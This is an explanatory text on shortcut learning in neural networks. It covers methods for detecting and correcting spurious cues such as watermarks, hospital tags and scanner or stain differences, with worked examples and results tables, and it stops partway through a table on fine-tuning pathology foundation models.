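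### Correcting a shortcut with few counterexamples

Removing part of a layer works when researchers know which part responds to the shortcut. In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods that apply more generally, under deliberately difficult conditions. In most of their tests, the network had 800 training pictures, and only eight of them showed the rarest combination of class and shortcut. One task was to recognise smiling faces when nearly all of them had a bold watermark and nearly all other faces had a faint one. Other shortcuts were background brightness, a person's sex, the colour of tissue samples from two hospitals and the size of ovarian follicles.

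Before correction, the smile classifier correctly classified about 94% of the validation pictures, which had the same bias as the training pictures. Delzer and Bender also measured its accuracy separately for each combination of expression and watermark. The average of these accuracies was 51.3%, about as good as guessing. The table gives the mean of this average over all nine tests. In these results, the methods that needed to know which pictures had the shortcut received correct labels.

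| Method | What it does | Mean group accuracy | Change in points, worst to best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% | |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group | 68.8% | −1.2 to +10.2 |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with more weight on groups with a high loss | 71.3% | +0.3 to +17.3 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the representation | 75.2% | +0.9 to +27.5 |
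| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% | −0.3 to +28.5 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds generated pictures in which only the shortcut has changed | 84.1% | 0.0 to +43.4 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation came first in six of the nine tests and second in two, but made no difference in one of the two tests on tissue samples. The method alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, then a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the classifier now predicts "smiling" only because the watermark is bolder, the teacher rejects that prediction and the method adds the altered picture to the training set as "not smiling", which supplies examples that the original data lacked.

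The ranking should be treated with some caution. Bender helped to develop the winning method, and both authors have written about it before. In this comparison, the method's teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, whereas in practice an expert would have to judge thousands of generated pictures. Deep feature reweighting works best with pictures held back from training, but here it reused training pictures that the network usually classified perfectly already, which left it little to correct. The two methods that did worst have done well elsewhere with hundreds of examples from the rarest groups, so the results apply mainly to very small datasets.

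All the methods except the best-performing one require labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels with SpRAy and found it much less reliable than one would expect from the horse example. The labels were nearly perfect when the shortcut was a bright or dark background, but unusable when it was a person's sex. For the smiling faces, only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand. The horse tag was easier to find because it was either present or absent and appeared on a fifth of the horse pictures. In the tissue samples, SpRAy grouped some pictures by a black bar across the image, an artefact the researchers had not been looking for.

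Averaging maps over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures, so it can't replace clustering. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep a separate map for each picture and compare three models: the model under inspection, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut. Regions that matter to the first and third models, beyond what the second explains, indicate the shortcut. The method then groups pictures with similar patterns. The groups had different error rates, which helps users decide which pictures to inspect. But the method requires labels for the suspected shortcut, so using it on the horse pictures would have required someone to suspect the tag first.

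## Tests with planted artefacts of whether explanations reveal an unknown bias

Finding the horse tag in pictures that contained it does not show how often the same kind of inspection misses a fault, because nobody knows how many faults a real dataset contains. Researchers can measure this by planting faults themselves. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on planted artefacts, then checked whether three kinds of explanation revealed them to someone who knew what to look for and to someone who did not.

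### Building a network with a known fault

The researchers used three sets of images: hand X-rays, which the network sorted into five stages of bone development; knee X-rays, which it graded for arthritis; and photographs of ten dog breeds. The three artefacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The researchers added an artefact to the training images of only one class, such as hands from before puberty, so that the artefact predicted that class.

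A network may ignore a planted artefact, so Adebayo and colleagues measured each network's reliance on it. They took images that lacked the artefact and that the network did not assign to the affected class, added the artefact, and ran the network again:

spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the affected class

If a tag makes the network reclassify 90 of 100 older hands as "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

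The spurious score detects the fault without any explanation method, but only for an artefact that the tester has thought of and can add to an image. To find out whether explanations could do more, the researchers compared the explanations from faulty and normal networks in three ways:

- *Known signal.* They gave the faulty network images with the artefact and compared its explanations with an ideal one that marks only the artefact. High similarity is good.
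- *Unknown signal.* They gave both networks images without the artefact and compared the two sets of explanations. High similarity is bad, because nothing would alert a tester who has only such images.
- *False alarm.* They gave the normal network images with the artefact and compared its explanations with the faulty network's, or with the ideal one. High similarity is bad, because the normal network does not use the artefact.

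### Attribution maps

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of attribution map. The simplest is the gradient, the sensitivity map described in the first section. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black. Guided backpropagation ignores negative signals on the way back through the network. The researchers compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, and called scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays, with false alarms measured against the ideal explanation.

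| Map | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm, tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they did not reveal the blur even when the tester knew about it. They also marked the tag in networks that did not use it. This problem was worst for the dog photographs, where the gradient maps of normal networks resembled the ideal map, in which only the tag matters, slightly more than those of faulty networks did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag in the map of a dog photograph is therefore very weak evidence that the network relies on the tag.

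Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal scores that the maps do not reveal the fault when the tag is absent. The scores clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. The other methods' maps of faulty and normal networks were only weakly similar on the paper's scale, so they did differ. But a tester usually has no normal network for comparison, and so would not know that a map was abnormal.

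### Concept activation vectors

A map can show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but blur is a property of a whole region and is hard to recognise from highlighted pixels. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) instead scores how important a concept is to a network's prediction. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method with examples such as the importance of stripes for recognising zebras.

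The user collects pictures that show the concept (30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random pictures. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, so it points from "no stripes" towards "stripes". The next step is to check whether moving a picture's representation *h* in that direction would raise the network's score *s* for the class:

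sensitivity = ∇*s*(*h*) · *v*

Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more "stripes" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with positive sensitivity, regardless of its size.

Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if the "concept" is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Unlike an ordinary probe, TCAV tests whether the output responds to the concept, but the user has to choose the concept.

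For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested the artefacts alongside six concepts a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, but was less reliable for the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the maps. When they tested only the six medical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks, so those scores did not reveal reliance on the hospital tag.

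Software can also propose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a candidate concept. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Influence functions

Influence functions explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that influenced it. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated how a prediction would change if a given example had been missing from the training data. They used estimates because retraining the network without each example in turn would take far too long.

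Giving a training example *z* a little extra weight ε in the average loss shifts the best parameters by about −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*). Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the example's loss, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change in the parameters. Removing one of *n* examples amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*, so

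change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive result means that the prediction would get worse without the example.

A model with one parameter can be used to check the approximation. Suppose that training sets the parameter to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, and that the loss is half the squared difference. Then *H* is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6. The method predicts that removing this example changes the parameter by −6/4, from 4 to 2.5. The average of the other three is 2, so the prediction is off by 0.5. With thousands of examples, each has so little weight that this error nearly disappears.

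The formula assumes that training has found the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits that meets these conditions. Deep networks do not meet them, so Adebayo and colleagues applied the method to a linear model they had trained to imitate each network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's.

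*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) had already used the method to find artefacts in text, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that Han's team knew which artefact to look for. Similarly, in the image tests, when the test image contained the artefact, the most influential training images for a faulty network were also more likely to contain it. This held for all three artefacts, including the blur, which the other methods had failed to detect.

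However, a common check on such rankings made the faulty network look better. The check counts how many of the top-ranked training images share the test image's class. All the tagged training images belonged to one class, so a network that matched tagged images with each other also matched images of the same class.

### Why images without the artefact hide the fault

A small example shows why a tester who looks only at clean images is likely to miss the fault. Let *b* be the evidence from the bones and *t* how much the corner of the image resembles the tag. A faulty network might compute its pre-puberty score as

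score = *b* + 5 × max(0, *t* − 1)

On a tagged image with *t* = 3, the tag adds 10 to the score and dominates the explanation. On a clean image *t* is 0, so the second term is zero and stays zero if *t* changes slightly, which means no gradient passes through the tag detector. An attribution map then shows only the bones, as it would for a normal network. Influence functions depend on the same gradients, so for a clean test image they should not be expected to rank tagged training images especially highly.

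The tester also has to choose the right class to explain. If the tag is evidence for "pre-puberty", an explanation of the network's score for "late puberty" may not show it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to test images that contain the suspected artefact and to explain the class that the artefact predicts, which is useful for confirming a suspicion.

Images without the artefact are the hardest case, though, and an artefact from data collection usually occurs in the test set too. Someone who inspects enough test images will then see explanations that highlight it, as happened with the horse tag, and has to recognise that it is irrelevant. The study with human participants is more informative about whether people recognise this.

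### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals, and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images. They then rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings.

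| Explanation | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: faulty model | Warned: normal model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group given both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty model. Been Kim, who led the development of TCAV, is an author of this study.

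Some explanations gave a little help to people who had no warning. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, the faulty model's median rating was a point lower than the normal model's, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. That shift, from "probably" to undecided, might lead a careful team to investigate further but would not stop a careless one. Influential images lowered both models' ratings equally, so they seem to have made people more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart.

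The study is decent evidence about ordinary users but weaker evidence about specialists. Ninety-nine of the participants had limited or no familiarity with machine learning, and the task involved dog breeds rather than X-rays. A radiologist may be quicker to see that a hospital tag is irrelevant to a child's age.

### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of a fault even if people do not notice it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained network is faulty. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on networks not used to train it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

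They also showed a weakness in the earlier similarity measures by comparing ideal attribution maps with pure noise maps in a toy task. The known-signal measure gave the ideal maps 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so it barely distinguished them. The divergence scores were 0.823 and 0.512.

For the main test, Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. Every type of explanation scored above 0.5. On one collection, the classifier identified faulty networks from their integrated-gradients maps with 98.7% to 100% accuracy. It did almost as well when the image had no artefact and came from an unaffected class, although a person could see nothing suspicious in those maps.

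This shows that the shortcut changed how the networks responded to other images too, which my small formula for the X-ray score leaves out.

For each artefact, however, Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on 70 faulty and 70 normal networks and tested it on another 30 of each. The faulty networks in both sets had the same planted artefact. Building such a collection requires already knowing the bias, so the score measures how much information an explanation contains but cannot be used to find an unknown fault in a single network.

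### Searches that start without a named bias

Three methods from 2026 come closer to the situation of a tester who has one model and no particular bias in mind. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the bias in an image classifier's mistakes. They cut images into patches and express the patches' activations as non-negative combinations of a few concept vectors. For each misclassified image, they change the activations in the direction that would correct the mistake and record which concepts appear or disappear.

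Suppose a network has learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water. It misses a waterbird standing on land, and the correction adds "water". It mistakes a landbird in front of a lake for a waterbird, and the correction removes "water". A concept's bias score is the average of two rates:

bias score = ½ × (net share of missed members to which the correction adds it + net share of wrongly included images from which the correction removes it)

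If the correction adds "water" to 70% of the missed waterbirds and removes it from 60% of the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any score above 0.55 as a bias.

In Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, the method flagged vegetation and open water. Suppressing the flagged concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts did not help. On photographs of faces, where hair colour correlated with sex, accuracy for the worst group rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the flagged concepts were mostly things like hair shape and lips and corresponded only weakly to sex. On coloured digits, suppression lowered the worst group's accuracy. The method also flagged one or two concepts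 on average in networks trained on digits whose colour predicted nothing.

This method is not given the bias, but Vitry and colleagues used the known biases in the bird and digit datasets to choose its threshold and other settings. The face dataset is the fairest test because they reused the settings from the birds, and its result was harder to interpret. The method also needs correct class labels and enough mistakes by the network to analyse. A network may make too few mistakes on a test set that shares its bias.

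Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a method that searches for suspected shortcuts and describes them in words. They selected real clips in which a target sound occurred together with another sound, such as applause with laughter, rather than mixing artificial sounds into recordings. They also trained a second classifier on clips without the extra sound. Their method silences short stretches of a clip to find the moments that most affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe those moments, and a language model extracts the recurring themes. A theme counts if at least three of the six models support it.

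| Target and extra sound | Recall with extra sound | Recall without it | Themes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

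The drop in recall (here an average over target and other clips) shows that the classifiers had learned four of the five shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them and described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut. None of the extra sounds appeared among the themes for the classifiers trained without them.

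The bias was unknown to the search, which had no information about the extra sounds, but Bolaños and colleagues knew which word to look for when they scored the results. A real user would also have to decide what to make of "sneezing" for dogs, or of "beep" and "explosion", which the method reported for the clean applause classifier. They traced the beeps to music that the method had cut off abruptly. The absence of false alarms therefore means only that the method did not wrongly report the planted shortcuts, and a user could still waste time on other themes. All the target clips in the skewed collections contained the extra sound, which made this test easier than one with clean examples only.

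For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose superficial patterns as short pieces of code, such as a check for the word "never". The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. It then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The program confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including known biases involving negation and shared words. It found no shortcut in use on a sentiment task.

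The final editing step is stronger evidence than any of the explanations Adebayo and colleagues tested, because it directly measures whether the tested model uses a pattern. The claim to discover unknown biases is weaker, because researchers have written about these negation and word-overlap biases for years, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on their papers.

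The most convincing discoveries are still of unplanted artefacts that surprised the researchers, such as the aeroplane padding and the black bar that Delzer and Bender found in tissue samples. But these cases cannot show how many other faults a method missed.

### No single layer to inspect

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are located in one particular layer, where a tester could look for them. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers and trained pairs of networks side by side, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with a shortcut. By letting the two networks share some blocks, they could measure how much each block contributed to the extra errors on clean test pictures.

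They distinguished two processes. A block *encodes* the spurious feature if replacing it with a block trained on clean pictures makes the rest of the network less prone to the shortcut. A block *forgets* real features if errors remain even when the later blocks train on clean pictures. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on small photographs with a handwritten digit blended into one corner. The digit matched the label in nearly all the training pictures and raised the error rate on clean pictures from 4.3% to 25.3%. Each figure is the share of that increase added when the measurement includes one more block.

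| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding the digit | 2.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% | 45.6% | 15.7% | 0.1% |
| Forgetting real features | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 19.3% | 76.1% |

The early and middle blocks mostly encoded the digit, and the last two blocks accounted for most of the forgetting. Training only the last block on clean pictures would therefore have avoided about three-quarters of the extra errors, which helps explain why retraining the last layer can work as a correction.

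Blocks also depend on each other. When Tsoy and Konstantinov measured each block separately, the encoding shares added up to about 144% and the forgetting shares to only 11%, so adding the separate effects gave the wrong total. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut.

The location varied with the shortcut and the network. A small vision transformer encoded most of the corner digit in its second and third blocks, while all four networks encoded the link between sex and hair colour mainly in the fifth. A tester who does not know the bias therefore cannot know in advance which layer to probe. Tsoy and Konstantinov's method cannot identify that layer, because it needs a version of the training data without the shortcut.

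## Medical images that reveal which hospital took them

Adebayo and colleagues added hospital tags to their X-rays, but ordinary medical images already contain signs of which hospital took them, because hospitals use different scanners, place different markers on patients and process their images differently. If one hospital sees more cases of a disease than another, a network can raise its score by recognising the hospital.

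### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai scans, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a network on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH and kept the Indiana scans for external testing.

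On new scans from the two training hospitals, the network had an AUC of 0.931, meaning it ranked a scan with pneumonia above one without it 93.1% of the time. On scans from Indiana, the AUC was 0.815.

The hospital alone could account for much of the higher figure. Suppose we pick one scan with pneumonia and one without at random from the pooled data. About 73% of the time, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai scan higher ranks the pair correctly. About 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those pairs right. That adds up to about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that ignored the images.

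The network scored 0.805 when tested on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone. It therefore did about as well in Indiana as at a single hospital from its training data, and the drop from 0.931 mainly shows that pooling the hospitals had inflated the test score. The Indiana figure is rough because it rests on only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Another experiment tested whether networks used the hospital an image came from. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two training hospitals. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% in every group but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

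| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on new scans from the same hospitals but tended to do worse on scans from other hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because the researchers had changed only the link between hospital and disease. Overfitting cannot explain the pattern, because the networks did well on new scans from the training hospitals.

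To find out what reveals the hospital, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify it and mapped the evidence in 49 regions of each image. The strongest evidence often came from a corner, where technicians place a metal token that marks the patient's left or right side. But in 100 NIH scans, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not have prevented identification. Because the maps explain the network trained to identify hospitals, they show which clues were available to the pneumonia networks but not which ones those networks used.

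### COVID-19 scans from separate collections

At Mount Sinai, the hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis. In the training data for many early COVID-19 detectors, the source of an image fully predicted the diagnosis, because developers had taken all the positive scans from one collection and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this arrangement in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, taking their 408 positive scans from websites and figures in scientific publications and their negative scans from the NIH collection.

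The resulting networks did well on held-out scans from the same sources but lost about half their performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish scans also did much worse on the others, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Using simpler networks did not reduce the gap. Counting a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it did not reduce the gap either, so a difference in labelling is less likely to explain the drop.

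Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left–right markers, image edges and the diaphragm. To look for differences that such maps might miss, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to make negative scans resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, as well as the markers and the image borders. The detectors usually gave the altered scans the opposite diagnosis. This showed that the generators had changed most of what the detectors relied on, but not how much the detectors relied on the lungs rather than the markers.

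When the researchers edited scans by hand to swap the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative scan, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative scan and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a scan, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from a few example scans, but the edits are direct evidence that markers and positioning affected the predictions.

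Testing at an outside hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in scans from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the original and outside hospitals, using it raises a network's score at both. Positioning differed between positive and negative scans in similar ways in both their datasets. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, though they inferred this share rather than measuring it.

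The usual corrections are also difficult to apply when source and diagnosis match perfectly. Some methods train a network to ignore where an image came from, but in this case a network that ignored every difference between the sources would also have to ignore the disease.

### How a tissue archive ties hospital to cancer

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which a laboratory stains and scans into very large digital images. Dyes, staining procedures and scanners vary between laboratories, so slides from one hospital tend to look alike. Developers now usually analyse slides with pathology foundation models, large image models pretrained on tissue slides, mostly without diagnostic labels. The model produces representations of small patches of each slide. As with CLIP and the other general-purpose models described earlier, developers train a small classifier on these representations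 for each task.

Many of the slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of data from more than 140 institutions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the cancer type can be determined from the code.

The institution's stain and scanner affect how the image looks, even though the code does not appear in it. If an institution contributed only one type of cancer, recognising its slides is enough to give the diagnosis, and if it contributed several, recognising them still narrows the possibilities. A random split into training and test slides preserves this link between institution and diagnosis in both sets, so using the shortcut raises the test score.

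### The robustness index

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) compares how strongly models represent the hospital and the cancer, using TCGA slides chosen so that the two were less closely linked. The slides cover five cancer types (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres, each of which supplied at least three of the cancer types. The dataset contains ten slides for each available combination of cancer type and centre, and ten patches from each slide, or 2,000 patches in total.

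For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations. Their robustness index is

*R* = (neighbours with the same cancer type, summed over all patches) / (neighbours from the same centre, summed over all patches)

If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. An index above 1 means patches with similar representations share a cancer type more often than they share a centre.

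Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Its predecessor, Virchow, scored 0.93. Newer versions were not always better, since Phikon scored 0.84 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

A model whose representations contained no information about cancer type or centre would also score about 1 on the index, because two random patches in this dataset have the same cancer type, or the same centre, each about 21% of the time. The index measures which of the two dominates the representations, not how much the model has learned.

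de Jong and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the centre and the cancer type. With Phikon-v2's representations, accuracy was 0.993 for the centre and 0.83 for the cancer type. Even with a version of Virchow2's representations, it was 0.957 for the centre and 0.786 for the cancer type. Some patches may contain too little tissue structure to identify the cancer, so perfect accuracy on that task may be impossible.

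### Neighbours that cause a wrong diagnosis

A classifier that recovers the centre shows only that the information is present. To test whether that information affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common cancer type among its closest training patches. Its errors are easy to trace because the neighbours that led to each wrong answer are known.

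Suppose the classifier labels a breast-cancer patch from centre A as colon cancer because two of its three nearest neighbours are colon patches. If the centre has no effect on the representations, each of those two is equally likely to come from any of the five centres, so the expected share from centre A is one-fifth. The analysis included only breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both.

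The share was above one-fifth for every model. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from the patch's own centre. The paper calls these same-centre neighbours "same-centre confounders". They contributed directly to the errors, since the classifier's output is just a count of the neighbours' labels.

The 95% applies only to patches that the classifier got wrong, so it does not mean that the centre determined 95% of all predictions. It also does not show how many errors would disappear if the centre had no influence.

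A classifier with learned weights might be able to ignore the parts of a representation that encode the centre. To check this, de Jong and colleagues compared the errors of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with those of the nearest-neighbour method. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that the nearest-neighbour method often misclassified because of their centre. This suggests that the centre affects both methods, but it is weaker evidence because some patches may be hard for any method to classify.

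Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, looked for an effect on whole-slide diagnosis, using 621 slides of six kinds of skin tumour from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. Their index measures only how tightly slides cluster by hospital, so it needs no diagnoses. Its correlation with the robustness index had an absolute value of 0.89. Models with less clustering tended to classify tumours better, but with eight models, a relationship that strong would occur by chance about one time in ten.

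### PathoROB and a margin for every patch

Jonah Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work into a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 20 models, 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes. It also uses a revised index. In the original version, a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre counts on both sides of the ratio, although it gives no indication of which similarity brought the two patches together. The revised index counts only neighbours that match in exactly one respect:

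revised index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours that have the same biological class but come from another centre, and OS is the number that have a different class but come from the same centre. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 30 and 40 neighbours, 25 match in both respects. Then 5 match only in cancer type and 15 only in centre, so the revised index is 5/20 = 0.25. The two versions have different scales. The revised index runs from 0 to 1, and biology dominates above 0.5.

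Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, report that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust. Adjusting the colours of the slides and then correcting the representations for differences between centres did not eliminate the drop in performance across centres.

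In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (July 2026), Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens found further problems with the revised index. The index ignores how far away the neighbours are, and it gives one score for a whole dataset, which can hide a group of patches on which a model does badly. It also leaves out any patch with no SO or OS neighbours close enough to count. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images used to detect the spread of breast cancer, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, depending on the model, so the models' scores were based on different patches.

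Their alternative gives every patch a margin. For each patch, they find the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, however far away they are, and calculate the mean distance to each set:

margin = (*d*(OS) − *d*(SO)) / (*d*(OS) + *d*(SO))

If the SO patches are at an average distance of 0.2 and the OS patches at 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A positive margin means that patches with the same biology from other centres are closer than patches with different biology from the same centre, and a negative margin means the reverse.

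On Camelyon, 13 of the 20 models had a positive median margin. The highest was 0.20, for Virchow2 and CONCH, and the lowest was −0.44, for Hibou-L. A simple classifier could distinguish tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy using either CONCH or Hibou-L, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference between them. Even DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs, had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the pathology models.

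The median margin can also hide poor results on some patches. CONCH and Virchow2 had the same median, but the margin was zero or negative for 22.5% of CONCH's patches and 12.9% of Virchow2's. Every model had a negative average margin over its worst tenth of patches.

Grisi and colleagues then checked whether the margin predicts reliance on a shortcut. They trained linear classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis, and measured how much performance fell. Models with higher margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets when the test images came from familiar centres, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from new ones.

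The revised index predicted the losses at familiar centres about as well, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.92. Both measures also ranked models almost exactly by how easily a classifier could identify the centre. The margin therefore adds little for choosing a model, but it can show which patches are vulnerable. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated this use on an individual model.

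### Retraining against stain and scanner effects

Two groups tried to correct the foundation models themselves in 2026. In July, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reported that further training raised the average revised index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* reported gains of 0.048 to 0.366 for seven models, using a method called SPECTRA. The table shows the five models that both groups retrained. The starting values are from the July paper, and those in the November paper differ by at most about 0.01.

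| Model | Before | July method | SPECTRA (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
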